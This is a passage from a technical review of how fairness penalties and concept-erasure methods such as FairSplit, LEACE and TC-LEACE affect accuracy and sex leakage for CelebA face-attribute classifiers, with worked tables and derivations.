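Few studies report how much a fairness penalty reduces accuracy for a single hair colour. Many average over dozens of attributes or test only a handful, and the CelebA label they use most often is "Attractive".

### Black hair and blond hair

The most detailed hair-colour figures come from Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*. They adapted a vision transformer, an image network with 86.6 million weights, to predict CelebA attributes, with sex as the protected attribute. Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights and trains only two small matrices, together called an adapter, whose product is added to some of those weights. In their scenario, a developer has the target labels and a compliance officer has the sex labels, and the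 two exchange adapters but not labels or classifiers.

The adversarial version trains the two adapters in turn. The officer's adapter changes the embedding so that a classifier predicts sex less accurately, and the developer's adapter then improves the prediction of the target. The orthogonality version trains one adapter to predict sex and adds a penalty meant to keep the developer's adapter from resembling it. The table shows balanced accuracy and the demographic parity gap, averaged over three runs.

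| CelebA label | Baseline: accuracy | Baseline: gap | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: gap | Orthogonality: accuracy | Orthogonality: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 90.2% | 13.3 | 87.1% | 10.8 | 90.5% | 13.0 |
| Blond hair | 94.5% | 27.4 | 91.6% | 22.4 | 94.8% | 27.2 |
| Bald | 96.2% | 8.6 | 96.2% | 12.8 | 98.4% | 8.5 |
| Attractive | 82.9% | 46.9 | 73.9% | 40.2 | 83.1% | 46.5 |
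| Smiling | 93.0% | 14.6 | 90.1% | 11.6 | 93.2% | 14.5 |
| Young | 86.5% | 30.3 | 74.5% | 36.1 | 87.0% | 30.5 |
| Wearing hat | 98.0% | 6.6 | 97.0% | 6.6 | 98.8% | 6.5 |
| Eyeglasses | 99.0% | 10.6 | 98.5% | 11.0 | 99.4% | 10.6 |

Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy by about 3 points for both hair colours and narrowed the parity gap by 5.0 points for blond hair and 2.5 points for black hair. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound does not imply any loss of accuracy for blond hair, because the remaining parity gap of 22.4 points is still slightly above CelebA's base-rate gap of about 21. Kamalaruban and colleagues think the alternating training itself probably lowered accuracy. For "Young", adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy by 12 points and widened the parity gap.

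The researchers conclude that the orthogonality method consistently reduces bias while maintaining or improving accuracy. For hair colour, however, it barely changed the parity gap, and it narrowed the equal opportunity gap for blond hair only from 16.7 to 15.8 points. The published formula for the orthogonality penalty may explain why. The penalty is smallest when the product of the two adapters' matrices is the identity matrix, but orthogonal adapters would make that product zero. The formula could be a misprint, but if it was used as printed, it would not make the adapters orthogonal.

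The result also depends on the fairness criterion. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (2022) presents a method for equalising precision between groups. For blond hair, the method cut the difference in precision between the sexes from 11.9 to 2.8 points, while accuracy went from 95.9% to 95.8%. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points for black hair and 0.3 points for brown hair. In Kamalaruban and colleagues' study, adversarial training widened the difference in precision for blond hair from 33 to 52 points. A method can therefore move a hair-colour classifier closer to demographic parity but further from equal precision.

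### The missing results for facial hair

Kamalaruban and colleagues did not test any facial-hair label. *Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)* (2024), which compares several fairness penalties on CelebA, covers only "Attractive", "Smiling" and "Wavy Hair". *SHaSaM* (2026) uses attributes strongly correlated with sex or age but excludes those with an extreme correlation, such as heavy makeup. The same rule would probably exclude beards and mustaches. Such exclusions are reasonable because CelebA has almost no bearded women. But they leave facial hair with the least evidence, although it has one of the largest base-rate gaps and theory predicts that demographic parity would greatly reduce accuracy for it.

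Baldness is a rough substitute, because it is also very rare in women. In Kamalaruban and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training reduced the equal opportunity gap for baldness from 43 points to 2.5, and the orthogonality method reduced it to 1.7. But the baseline predicted baldness for only about six of the roughly 17,700 women in the test images. Its precision and true positive rate for women imply that the dataset labelled only three or four of the 17,700 bald, and that the baseline found about half of them. Detecting one or two more could explain the entire improvement.

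As in the earlier mustache example, balanced accuracy does not reveal the false positives. Adversarial training left balanced accuracy for baldness at 96.2% but lowered precision from 58% to 30%, so most of the people the network labelled bald were not bald.

### Splitting the embedding in two

*FairSplit* reports the trade-off in more detail, mainly for "Attractive". Its method, also called FairSplit, trains an encoder and divides the coordinates of the embedding into a "Fair Space" and a "Sensitive Space". The classifier receives only the Fair Space. The encoder can put information about sex in the Sensitive Space instead of having to suppress it.

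The training objective is

L = L_task + L_comp + ρ_f · HSIC(Fair Space, sex) − ρ_s · HSIC(Sensitive Space, sex)

The first HSIC term reduces information about sex in the Fair Space, and the second helps retain it in the Sensitive Space. The weights ρ_f and ρ_s set the strength of each. The compression term L_comp pulls faces with the same target label together in the Fair Space and faces of the same sex together in the Sensitive Space.

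A formula assigns each coordinate to one of the two spaces. Let V_y be how much the coordinate varies among faces with the same target label, and V_s how much it varies among faces of the same sex. Then

b = V_s / (V_y + V_s)

and the coordinate goes to the Fair Space if b is above 0.5. For example, a coordinate with V_y = 2 and V_s = 6 has b = 0.75. It is more consistent within target classes than within sexes, so the classifier gets to use it. Training alternates between updating the network and recalculating b, which it averages over batches so that coordinates do not keep switching sides.

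The paper also proves an upper limit on the difference between the groups' average raw scores. For a linear classifier, the limit is proportional to √d_f · √HSIC, where d_f is the number of coordinates in the Fair Space and HSIC takes a linear form that depends only on group means. On CelebA, the limit was 2.4 times the measured difference. Because the limit applies to average raw scores, it does not directly cap the gap in labels after the classifier applies a threshold.

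### FairSplit and its competitors on "Attractive"

The main experiment used a ResNet-18 encoder, CelebA images reduced to 48 × 48 pixels, and five random seeds. It compared FairSplit with an unconstrained baseline and seven fairness methods. The researchers chose each method's setting by the 95% rule, based on average precision and the parity gap. All figures below are percentages or percentage points. The paper reports the sum of the two error-rate gaps, so the last column comes from subtraction.

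| Method | Average precision | Parity gap | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | 84.5 | 52.8 | 36.8 | 38.2 |
| Adversarial training | 84.9 | 45.9 | 26.0 | 31.1 |
| FairMixup (blends of the two groups) | 83.1 | 37.2 | 19.5 | 20.3 |
| MMD-B-Fair (MMD on embeddings) | 80.4 | 37.1 | 17.9 | 24.8 |
| DRAlign (alignment of inner layers) | 80.3 | 31.7 | 12.4 | 17.5 |
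| Prejudice remover (mutual information) | 80.6 | 25.1 | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| HSIC on outputs | 81.3 | 23.9 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| MCDP penalty | 80.6 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| FairSplit | 80.4 | 18.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

FairSplit reduced the parity gap by 34.5 points and lowered average precision by 4.1 points. Its parity gap was 2.1 points smaller than the MCDP penalty's, but the standard deviations across seeds were 1.1 points for FairSplit and 2.4 for the MCDP penalty, so it is uncertain which does better on parity. The difference in false positive rates is clearer. The parity gap for MMD-B-Fair, the matching penalty on embeddings, had a standard deviation of 13.3 points across seeds, so its average is weak evidence of what such a penalty can achieve.

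Adversarial training slightly improved both measures. This is consistent with the lower bound, because the gap of 45.9 points is still above the base-rate gap of 40 for this label. FairSplit's gap was well below 40, which is possible only with some errors.

Removing parts of FairSplit shows where the improvement came from. An HSIC independence penalty on the whole embedding, with no split, reduced the parity gap to 26.6 points at an average precision of 80.7%. Adding the split without the loss terms for the Sensitive Space lowered the gap to 22.2 points, and adding those terms lowered it to 18.3. Average precision stayed between 80.1% and 80.7% throughout, so most of the accuracy loss came with the HSIC penalty. As the gap narrowed, the number of coordinates available to the classifier fell from 512 to 391 and then to 334.

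Without the HSIC penalty on the Fair Space, the average gap was 51.7 points, almost the same as the baseline's. Removing the compression term for the Fair Space made no difference on CelebA, but it lowered F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) by 1.7 points for predicting age groups in UTKFace, another face dataset.

The loss of average precision also depended on the encoder. The researchers tested five networks with the settings they had chosen for ResNet-18. The loss ranged from 2.3 points with EfficientNetV2-S to 9.3 with MobileNetV4-S, and the reduction in the parity gap ranged from 38% to 65%. Retuning for each network might reduce this variation. In another test on ResNet-18, the split still helped a classifier with extra nonlinear layers. Its parity gap was 23.1 points, compared with 18.3 for a linear classifier, because it can use traces of sex that a linear one cannot.

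FairSplit needs reasonably accurate sex labels during training. Deleting 30% of the labels raised the parity gap to 28.0 points, still far below the baseline's, but making 30% of them wrong eliminated the improvement.

### Frozen encoders and a change of target

The researchers also froze three large encoders and trained a small network on their output to predict high cheekbones, with the split applied to the network's 256 coordinates. Two encoders were versions of CLIP, and the third was DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, average precision fell from 94.5% to 90.8% and the parity gap fell from 27.1 to 15.4 points. With DINOv2, average precision fell from 94.4% to 90.7% and the gap fell from 28.7 to 15.2 points.

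The researchers then kept the Fair Space fixed and, without using sex labels, trained a new linear classifier on it to predict whether a person was young.

| Frozen encoder | Average precision for "Young", baseline | FairSplit | Parity gap, baseline | FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 96.5% | 93.1% | 21.4 points | 9.1 points |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 96.6% | 93.6% | 23.4 points | 12.2 points |
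| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 95.2% | 90.9% | 23.5 points | 9.1 points |

The benefit carried over to the new target, but so did a loss of 3 to 4 points. This is encouraging for embeddings shared by several tasks, but the test covered only one pair of related facial attributes, so it doesn't show that the same Fair Space would work for hair colour or beards.

"Wavy Hair", which has a base-rate gap of 31 points, is the only hair attribute in the FairSplit experiments. With the larger CLIP encoder, FairSplit lowered the parity gap from 35.4 to 26.6 points and average precision from 85.6% to 83.3%. A linear probe predicted sex from the Fair Space with a balanced accuracy of only 64%, but a small neural network reached 95%. On the ResNet-18 model for "Attractive", even a linear probe reached 88%, slightly more than its 86% on the baseline's embedding. FairSplit can therefore shrink disparities without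 hiding sex. An operator who wants privacy would need another method, especially as the Sensitive Space is designed to store sex.

### Changing only the base-rate gap

*FairSplit* includes a controlled test of how much of the accuracy loss comes from unequal base rates. Comparisons between attributes cannot show this, because the attributes also differ in how visible they are and how consistently people label them. The researchers took one task, predicting smiles from frozen CLIP embeddings, and resampled the images so that the difference between the sexes in how often people smiled ranged from 5 to 45 percentage points. They kept the overall share of smiling faces, the share of each sex, the number of images and all training settings the same.

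| Base-rate gap | Average precision, baseline | Average precision, FairSplit | Cost | Parity gap, baseline | Parity gap, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5% | 96.6% | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 97.5% | 96.4% | 1.1 | 14.4 | 6.6 |
| 25 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 24.7 | 12.6 |
| 35 | 97.8% | 93.9% | 3.9 | 35.4 | 17.4 |
| 45 | 98.0% | 91.3% | 6.7 | 45.7 | 20.3 |

The cost rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points, as expected from the lower bound. Under that bound, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 4.3 points in the first row (5 − 0.7) and 24.7 points in the last (45 − 20.3). The baseline's average precision rose slightly over the same range, because knowing a person's sex helps a classifier more when sex is a better predictor of smiling.

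However, the penalty also removed much more disparity in the later rows, narrowing the parity gap by 3.3 points in the first row and 25.4 in the last. For each point of average precision lost, the parity gap narrowed by 3.7 points at the smallest base-rate gap, 3.8 at the largest, and somewhat more in between. Since this ratio hardly changed, larger base-rate gaps led to larger losses in this experiment mainly because there was more disparity to remove. The losses would have differed more between rows if the researchers had required the same final parity gap in each.

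### Whether people of each sex get worse predictions

A fall in pooled accuracy need not mean worse predictions within each sex. The published gaps for FairSplit are detailed enough to check this. In CelebA, 51.3% of faces have the "Attractive" label and 58.3% show women. Together with the 40-point base-rate gap, this means that about 68% of women and 28% of men have the label. The share of a group that a classifier labels attractive is its base rate times the true positive rate (TPR), plus the remaining share times the false positive rate (FPR). Subtracting the men's share from the women's gives

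parity gap = 0.40 · (TPR_men − FPR_men) + 0.68 · (TPR gap) + 0.32 · (FPR gap)

The baseline's balanced accuracy is 69% for both men and women. For men, it is (100 + x)/2, where x is the difference between their true and false positive rates in percentage points. Solving 52.8 = 0.40x + 0.68 × 36.8 + 0.32 × 38.2 gives an x of about 39. For FairSplit, if the true and false positive rates were still slightly higher for women than for men, x is again about 39, and balanced accuracy is 70% for each sex.

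Within each sex, FairSplit therefore separated faces with the label from faces without it about as well as the baseline did. Pooled balanced accuracy still fell from about 76% to 70%, almost entirely because FairSplit no longer gave women the label more readily than men. These estimates are for one decision threshold and use rounded averages, but they suggest that neither sex received worse predictions.

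For blond hair, Kamalaruban and colleagues report both the difference and the ratio between the sexes for each rate, which is enough to calculate the rates. For instance, if the false positive rates differ by 8.2 points and the lower is 0.229 times the higher, they must be 10.6% and 2.4%. The columns headed "BA" and "DP" in the paper's table of ratios contain these ratios, not balanced accuracy and the parity gap.

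| Blond hair | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97% | 93% | 80% | 77% |
| False positive rate | 10.6% | 10.9% | 2.4% | 6.4% |
| Share labelled blond | 31% | 30% | 4% | 8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 93% | 91% | 89% | 85% |

The parity gap shrank mainly because the network labelled additional men as blond, most of whom were not. After adversarial training, about 20% of the men it labelled blond had blond hair according to CelebA, down from 41%. It also missed more of the blond men and women. Predictions were already less accurate for men than for women, and they worsened more for men.

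False positive rates for black hair also rose, from about 16% to 19% for men and from 9% to 13% for women. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* reports that adversarial training in its hair-colour experiment lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 75.7% in the group with lower accuracy. The reported accuracy gaps imply that the other group's accuracy fell from about 83.9% to 82.5%.

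*Fairness GAN*, an older method that generates new training images instead of adding a penalty to the embedding, shows a similar pattern for "Attractive". Its version for demographic parity raised the classifier's false positive rate from 40% to 52% for women and from 9% to 24% for men. The share of attractive faces the classifier missed rose from 12% to 18% for women and fell slightly, from 42% to 41%, for men. Balanced accuracy therefore dropped from 74% for both groups to 65% for women and 68% for men.

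### When the gap closes because the classifier stops working

Some penalties remove nearly all disparity because they leave the model almost unable to predict the target. In *Learning to Ignore*, Boedi and Grabner (2021) added a layer of 124 units to VGG19, a frozen image network, and trained it to predict "Attractive". Their penalty measures the distance from each face's embedding to the nearest embedding of a person of the other sex with the same target label.

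| Fairness weight | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 47 points | 31 points |
| 0.05 | 64% | 23 points | 25 points |
| 0.07 | 62% | 22 points | 23 points |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |

At the highest weight, the classifier was only about 4 points more accurate than one that labels everyone attractive. The lower bound permits an accuracy of more than 80% at exact parity for this label, so unequal base rates do not explain most of the loss. A better explanation is that the penalty compares people with the same target label, which pushes the classifier towards equal error rates for women and men. When those rates are equal, the last two terms in the formula for the parity gap are zero, leaving 0.40 · (TPR − FPR). The gap can then be zero only if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier is guessing. The researchers report that true negative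 rates became low for both women and men.

Boedi and Grabner also trained an embedding with a fairness weight of 0.07 and then gave the classifier the sex label back. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, close to the baseline's 73%, but the parity gap rose to 63 points, compared with the baseline's 47. Much of the accuracy that the fairness penalty had removed evidently came from using sex to predict the target label.

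Liu and colleagues also measured large accuracy losses on "Attractive", although they write in the main text that their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty generally reduces accuracy by less than 3.1%. In their CelebA table, the penalty lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 65.1%, and MMD lowered it to 62.5%, with parity gaps of around 1 point. These figures are a better guide to the accuracy loss for face images than the smaller losses on tabular data.

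### Levelling down

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that fairness methods often make predictions worse for every group. They trained classifiers on CelebA with sex as the protected attribute and varied the strength of a penalty on the equal opportunity gap. As the gap shrank, accuracy fell both overall and in the worst-served group. Other fairness methods they tested also made predictions worse for all groups, with larger losses for the groups whose predictions had been best. In law and philosophy, levelling down means achieving equality by making the better-off worse off. Zietlow and colleagues describe their finding as more extreme because the worse-off lose too.

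Their explanation starts from three sources of error in each group:

error = N + B + V

N is noise in the labels, B (bias) is the systematic error that a type of model makes even after averaging over many possible training sets, and V (variance) is the additional error that comes from learning from one particular training set. For a small model on tabular data, N and B dominate, and both are visible in the training data. A penalty can then shift errors from one group to another. A large image network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so B is close to zero. Zietlow and colleagues also treat N as zero, since each image has a single fixed label. The difference between two groups' error rates is then approximately

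|V_A − V_B|

This difference appears only on new images, so a penalty calculated from training images has almost nothing to correct, as with the hair-colour network that memorised the blond men in its training set. The penalty can still narrow the gap on test images by making the network worse overall, since a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates for every group. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that penalties may do this by adding noise to the training updates.

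The argument applies to criteria based on error rates, such as equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not to demographic parity. A network that has memorised CelebA still labels far more women than men blond, so a parity penalty has a gap to correct on the training images. The argument also may not explain Kamalaruban and colleagues' results, because they trained only small adapters, for five passes through the data, and may not have fitted the training images as closely. Their losses show that levelling down can occur in other ways.

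Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy in the worst-served group, which a method can raise only by improving predictions for that group. They advise against using that group's true positive rate instead, because a classifier that labels everyone positive scores 100%. Their own method adds varied synthetic images of the worst-served group, and in their tests it was the only one that improved accuracy for disadvantaged groups.

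### The ethical objection and its limits

The moral case against levelling down is that it makes some people worse off and no one better off. If a hair-colour classifier correctly labels 80% of blond men and 97% of blond women as blond, lowering both figures to 75% would reduce its equal opportunity gap to zero, but it would label both groups correctly less often. Someone who values equality for the sake of the disadvantaged group has no reason to prefer the new classifier.

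*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* applies this objection to medicine, where a wrong prediction can mean a missed skin cancer. It argues that lowering accuracy for any group conflicts with the medical ethics principles of doing good and avoiding harm. It therefore requires a fair model to have no higher expected loss in any group than an unconstrained model trained on everyone. This standard would rule out the adversarial hair-colour classifiers above, since both sexes lost accuracy.

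Defenders of fairness penalties can reply that accuracy measures agreement with the labels, which does not always benefit the people in the photographs. *FairSplit* notes that when labels reflect historical bias, an accurate model may still be unfair. The reply is partly convincing for "Attractive", because the label records the taste of a small group of annotators. It is much less convincing for blond hair, because although the boundary between blond and brown is vague, labelling a plainly dark-haired man blond is a mistake.

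Another reply is that less accurate labels do not necessarily leave a group worse off. Suppose a company used the "Attractive" label to decide whom to invite to a casting call. The *Fairness GAN* classifier labelled men less accurately than before, but it also labelled more of them attractive, so more men would have been invited. If the number of places were fixed, inviting one person would mean not inviting another, and the distribution of positive labels could matter as much as their accuracy. This reply does not apply to uses such as medical diagnosis or searching a photo library, where an incorrect positive label usually benefits nobody.

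Zietlow and colleagues similarly limit their own recommendation, advising against methods that worsen predictions for every group only where "the accuracy of any group is a primary concern". Such methods might still suit applications where something else, such as privacy, matters more. An operator might accept less accurate hair-colour labels to get embeddings that do not reveal a person's sex, but would then have to show that the method actually hides sex. The Fair Space for wavy hair does not, since a small neural network could still predict sex from it with 95% balanced accuracy.

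## What linear erasure leaves behind and which comparisons lose accuracy

The studies in this section test post-hoc methods, which edit embeddings from frozen encoders. They do not train with a distribution-matching penalty, so the drop in accuracy they measure may differ from the drop a penalty would cause. However, they trace the drop to particular comparisons between faces, and their main theorem applies to any embedding, including one trained with a penalty. The experiments test only attribute prediction, not face recognition.

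### Equalising the means with LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a group exactly when every group has the same mean embedding. The method of the same name makes the means equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. With two groups, its formula reduces to

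x′ = x − t(x) · δ, where t(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here μ is the mean of all embeddings, Σ is their covariance matrix, and δ is the women's mean minus the men's. t(x) is a linear score for sex that is on average exactly 1 higher for women than for men, so subtracting t(x) · δ makes the two means equal. Σ⁻¹ accounts for numbers in the embedding that vary together, which keeps the overall change small. Fitting the formula requires sex labels, but applying it to a new face does not.

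After this edit, every linear score has the same average for women and men, so a linear probe fitted to the edited embeddings does no better than guessing. A nonlinear probe may still succeed, because LEACE removes only one direction and the groups can differ in many other ways. In the earlier example with women at −1 and +1 and men at 0, the means are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing. The researchers conjecture that no method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the embedding, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose.

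The researchers also tested a profession classifier on text embeddings of short biographies. Removing gender from the embeddings lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and reduced the root-mean-square difference in true positive rates between women and men across professions from 19.8 to 8.4 points. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the edited embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 15.8 points. An operator who shares edited embeddings for others to train on can expect results closer to those of the refitted classifier.

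### Why sex reappears within target classes

He and colleagues prove that when base rates are unequal, an embedding can hide sex both overall and among people with the same target label only if it carries no information about the target.

To see why, suppose an embedding reveals nothing about sex among people with the same label, and consider any region of the embedding space.

1. Let h₁ be the share of people with the target attribute whose embeddings fall in the region, and h₀ the share of people without it. By assumption, these shares are the same for women and men.
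2. If the base rates are b_w for women and b_m for men, the region contains a share h₀ + b_w(h₁ − h₀) of all women and h₀ + b_m(h₁ − h₀) of all men.
3. The two shares differ by (b_w − b_m)(h₁ − h₀).
4. If the embedding is also independent of sex overall, this difference must be zero. The base rates differ, so h₁ must equal h₀.
5. The same holds for every region, so people with and without the attribute have the same distribution of embeddings. No classifier can then predict the target better than by guessing.

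In CelebA, about 68% of women and 28% of men have the "Attractive" label. If a region of the embedding space contained 90% of the faces with the label and 10% of those without it, in both sexes, it would contain 64.4% of all women and 32.4% of all men. The embedding would therefore reveal information about sex just by encoding the label.

To hide sex overall and still predict the "attractive" label, an embedding has to offset the difference in how often women and men are given that label. It can do this by making women look less "attractive" than men with the same label, but anyone who knows the label can then use the offset to infer sex. This is a version of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds.

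The same argument works with average scores in place of regions, so it also covers LEACE and linear classifiers. Equal base rates would remove the conflict, but LEACE could still leave information about sex within each class. For example, blond women may differ from blond men in one direction and dark-haired women from dark-haired men in another, but LEACE removes only one direction.

### Which comparisons lose accuracy

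He and colleagues measure accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the attribute than to a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Because AUROC compares pairs of people, it can be split into comparisons between people of the same sex and comparisons between people of different sexes.

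Suppose a linear classifier's average score is d higher for people with the target label than for people without it, in both sexes. If m_w and m_m are the average scores of women and men without the label, the averages over all women and all men are m_w + b_w · d and m_m + b_m · d. LEACE makes these two averages equal, so

m_w − m_m = −β · d, where β = b_w − b_m

The value β is the base-rate gap, written as a fraction with its sign. When the label is more common in women, the edit gives every woman a handicap of β · d compared with a man who has the same label. Comparisons within one sex do not change, because both people have the same handicap. Comparisons across the sexes do change. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread in all four groups, then

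- AUROC for women with the label against men without it = Φ((1 − β) · z)
- AUROC for men with the label against women without it = Φ((1 + β) · z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the AUROC within each sex. For "Attractive", β is 0.40. Assuming an AUROC of 0.84 within each sex, which makes z about 1, the results are as follows.

| Comparison | Share of pairs | AUROC without the handicap | AUROC with it |
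|---|---|---|---|
| Two people of the same sex | 43.6% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Woman with the label, man without | 47.7% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Man with the label, woman without | 8.7% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Comparisons that follow the association lose accuracy, and they are over five times as common as the reverse comparisons, which gain accuracy. A classifier that used sex as a shortcut would start with a higher AUROC and lose more after erasure. For blond hair, with a gap of 21 points and an assumed AUROC of 0.97 within each sex, the same calculation gives an overall AUROC loss of about 0.017.

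### The test on 85 pairs of attributes

He and colleagues tested these predictions on CelebA with four general-purpose encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, each with a target attribute and one to erase, and kept the 85 pairs for which every test set had at least 100 images of each combination. The final experiment used 161,840 images of 8,142 people whom they had set aside while forming their hypotheses. No person appeared in both training and test data. They also trained the attackers, which are probes for recovering the erased attribute, on different people from those used to fit LEACE.

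On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair and encoder. On new faces, linear attackers reached 0.538 to 0.554 on average, depending on the encoder, because the groups' mean embeddings were no longer exactly equal. Nonlinear attackers reached 0.863 to 0.903. An attacker who also knew the target label reached 0.860 to 0.900 among people with the same label. After erasure, that attacker kept 91.5% to 97.3% of its original advantage over guessing.

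Linear classifiers for the target lost accuracy mainly on cross-group pairs, where the theory predicts a loss. These pairs, in which one person has the erased attribute and the other does not, accounted for between 76% and 80% of the loss.

| Average AUROC loss on cross-group pairs | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All 85 pairs of attributes | 0.011 to 0.014 | 0.0006 to 0.0017 |
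| The 28 most strongly associated pairs | 0.031 to 0.039 | 0.0010 to 0.0031 |

The formula predicted the linear classifiers' loss with an average error of 0.0018 to 0.0029 when it used the within-group AUROC after the edit. The error was slightly higher, 0.0027 to 0.0033, when it used the AUROC from the original embeddings. A regression on the size of the base-rate gap alone had an error of 0.014, about as large as the loss. An operator can therefore estimate the loss from LEACE for linear classifiers before editing anything.

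Nonlinear classifiers lost little accuracy, and nonlinear attackers could still recover the attribute, because linear erasure left most of the information in the embedding. The classifiers' small loss is therefore not evidence that an operator can hide an attribute without losing much accuracy.

Sex was the erased attribute in only two of the 85 pairs, where the targets were bangs and a slightly open mouth, with base-rate gaps of 12 and 10 points. The rule on minimum numbers would also exclude beards with sex erased, because CelebA has almost no bearded women. The study supports the formula across many facial attributes, but it does not directly measure how much accuracy falls for hair colour or beards when sex is removed.

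### Leakage tests that a leaky embedding can pass

Fitting a linear probe to the edited data is a poor test of leakage, because LEACE guarantees a score of 0.5 there. Another common test compares an attacker's score with what the target label alone reveals. Someone who knows only the label can predict the protected attribute with an AUROC of

0.5 + |β| / 2

This is 0.70 for sex and "Attractive". If an attacker who sees only the embedding scores higher, the embedding must reveal something about sex beyond the label. A lower score doesn't show that the embedding reveals nothing more, because the edit may have made comparisons between people with different labels less accurate while leaving sex detectable among people with the same label.

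He and colleagues found such a case in 19,237 chest X-rays. The target was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE was applied to embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, an attacker could predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.804. This was below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so the embedding passed the test. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the attacker still reached 0.771.

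The researchers recommend testing nonlinear attackers within each target class and reporting the results for each class separately. For hair colour, this would mean testing how well a neural network can predict sex among blond people, and separately among everyone else. The result for blond people would be noisy because CelebA contains few blond men.

### Erasing within target classes

The theorem suggests removing only the differences between women and men who have the same target label. He and colleagues do this with Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE). For hair colour, it would make the mean embedding of blond women equal that of blond men, and do the same for people who are not blond. It removes up to two directions instead of one. The overall means still differ in proportion to the base-rate gap, so a linear probe can still infer sex from hair colour, but women's scores no longer have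 to be shifted relative to men's to make the overall means equal. Fitting the method requires labels for both attributes and enough people in each combination, but applying it requires neither label.

In the X-ray experiment, the method avoided most of the loss without letting the attacker do better within a diagnosis.

| X-ray embeddings | AUROC for pneumothorax, linear classifier | AUROC for a chest tube, same diagnosis |
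|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, the linear classifier detected treated cases of pneumothorax less well than untreated ones, which is the kind of disadvantage the formula describes. TC-LEACE removed this effect, but neither method stopped nonlinear attackers. With two other encoders, the attacker scored about 0.02 higher after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

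SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, preserves the covariance between the embedding and the target, but its results for retrained linear models were within 0.009 of LEACE's. It still equalises the overall means, so the conflict remains. A simpler method, which subtracts the overall difference between the groups from each person's embedding, did worse. It raised a nonlinear attacker's AUROC within a diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. Part of that difference came from the disease itself, so subtracting it pushed apart patients with the same diagnosis.

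On CelebA, TC-LEACE lowered the cross-group loss of linear classifiers from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007. The benefit was largest for the 28 most strongly associated pairs, where TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. For the 29 most weakly associated pairs, TC-LEACE was worse than LEACE by less than 0.001, probably because it removes an extra direction. Attackers who knew the target label did slightly worse after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

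The main hypothesis for CelebA, that TC-LEACE would reduce the cross-group loss over all 85 pairs, failed its planned test. The four encoders gave p-values of 0.014 to 0.039 before correction. Because running twelve tests makes a chance success more likely, the researchers applied the Holm correction, which raised the p-values to between 0.056 and 0.109, above their limit of 0.05. The larger gain for strongly associated pairs was not one of the twelve tests. It fits the theory and the X-ray result, but still needs to be confirmed in a new experiment on faces.

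### Nonlinear erasure with MANCE

A nonlinear eraser has to remove more than a difference in means. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the idea that embeddings of real images occupy a thin, curved region of the embedding space. Moving an embedding out of that region is likely to damage other information. Their method repeats four steps for 60 rounds:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the attribute to be erased, and retrain it every eight rounds.
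2. For each embedding, find the direction in which a small move would change the prediction most.
3. Keep only the part of that direction along which nearby embeddings of real images also vary.
4. Move the embedding by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most.

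Avitan and colleagues erased each of CelebA's 40 attributes in turn from CLIP embeddings. To measure what else was lost, they averaged the accuracy of probes for five other attributes, either the five most correlated with the erased one or the five least correlated. They compared methods at fixed limits on how far this average could fall, reporting for each method the stage of erasure that left the least leakage within the limit. Leakage here means a new probe's plain accuracy minus the accuracy of always choosing the more common label.

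The table counts the attributes whose leakage fell to within half a point of zero. The strongest earlier nonlinear method in the comparison was Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues that lowers HSIC in stages.

| Limit on the average loss | MANCE++, least correlated | Obliviator, least correlated | MANCE++, most correlated | Obliviator, most correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 35 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
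| 3 points | 39 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
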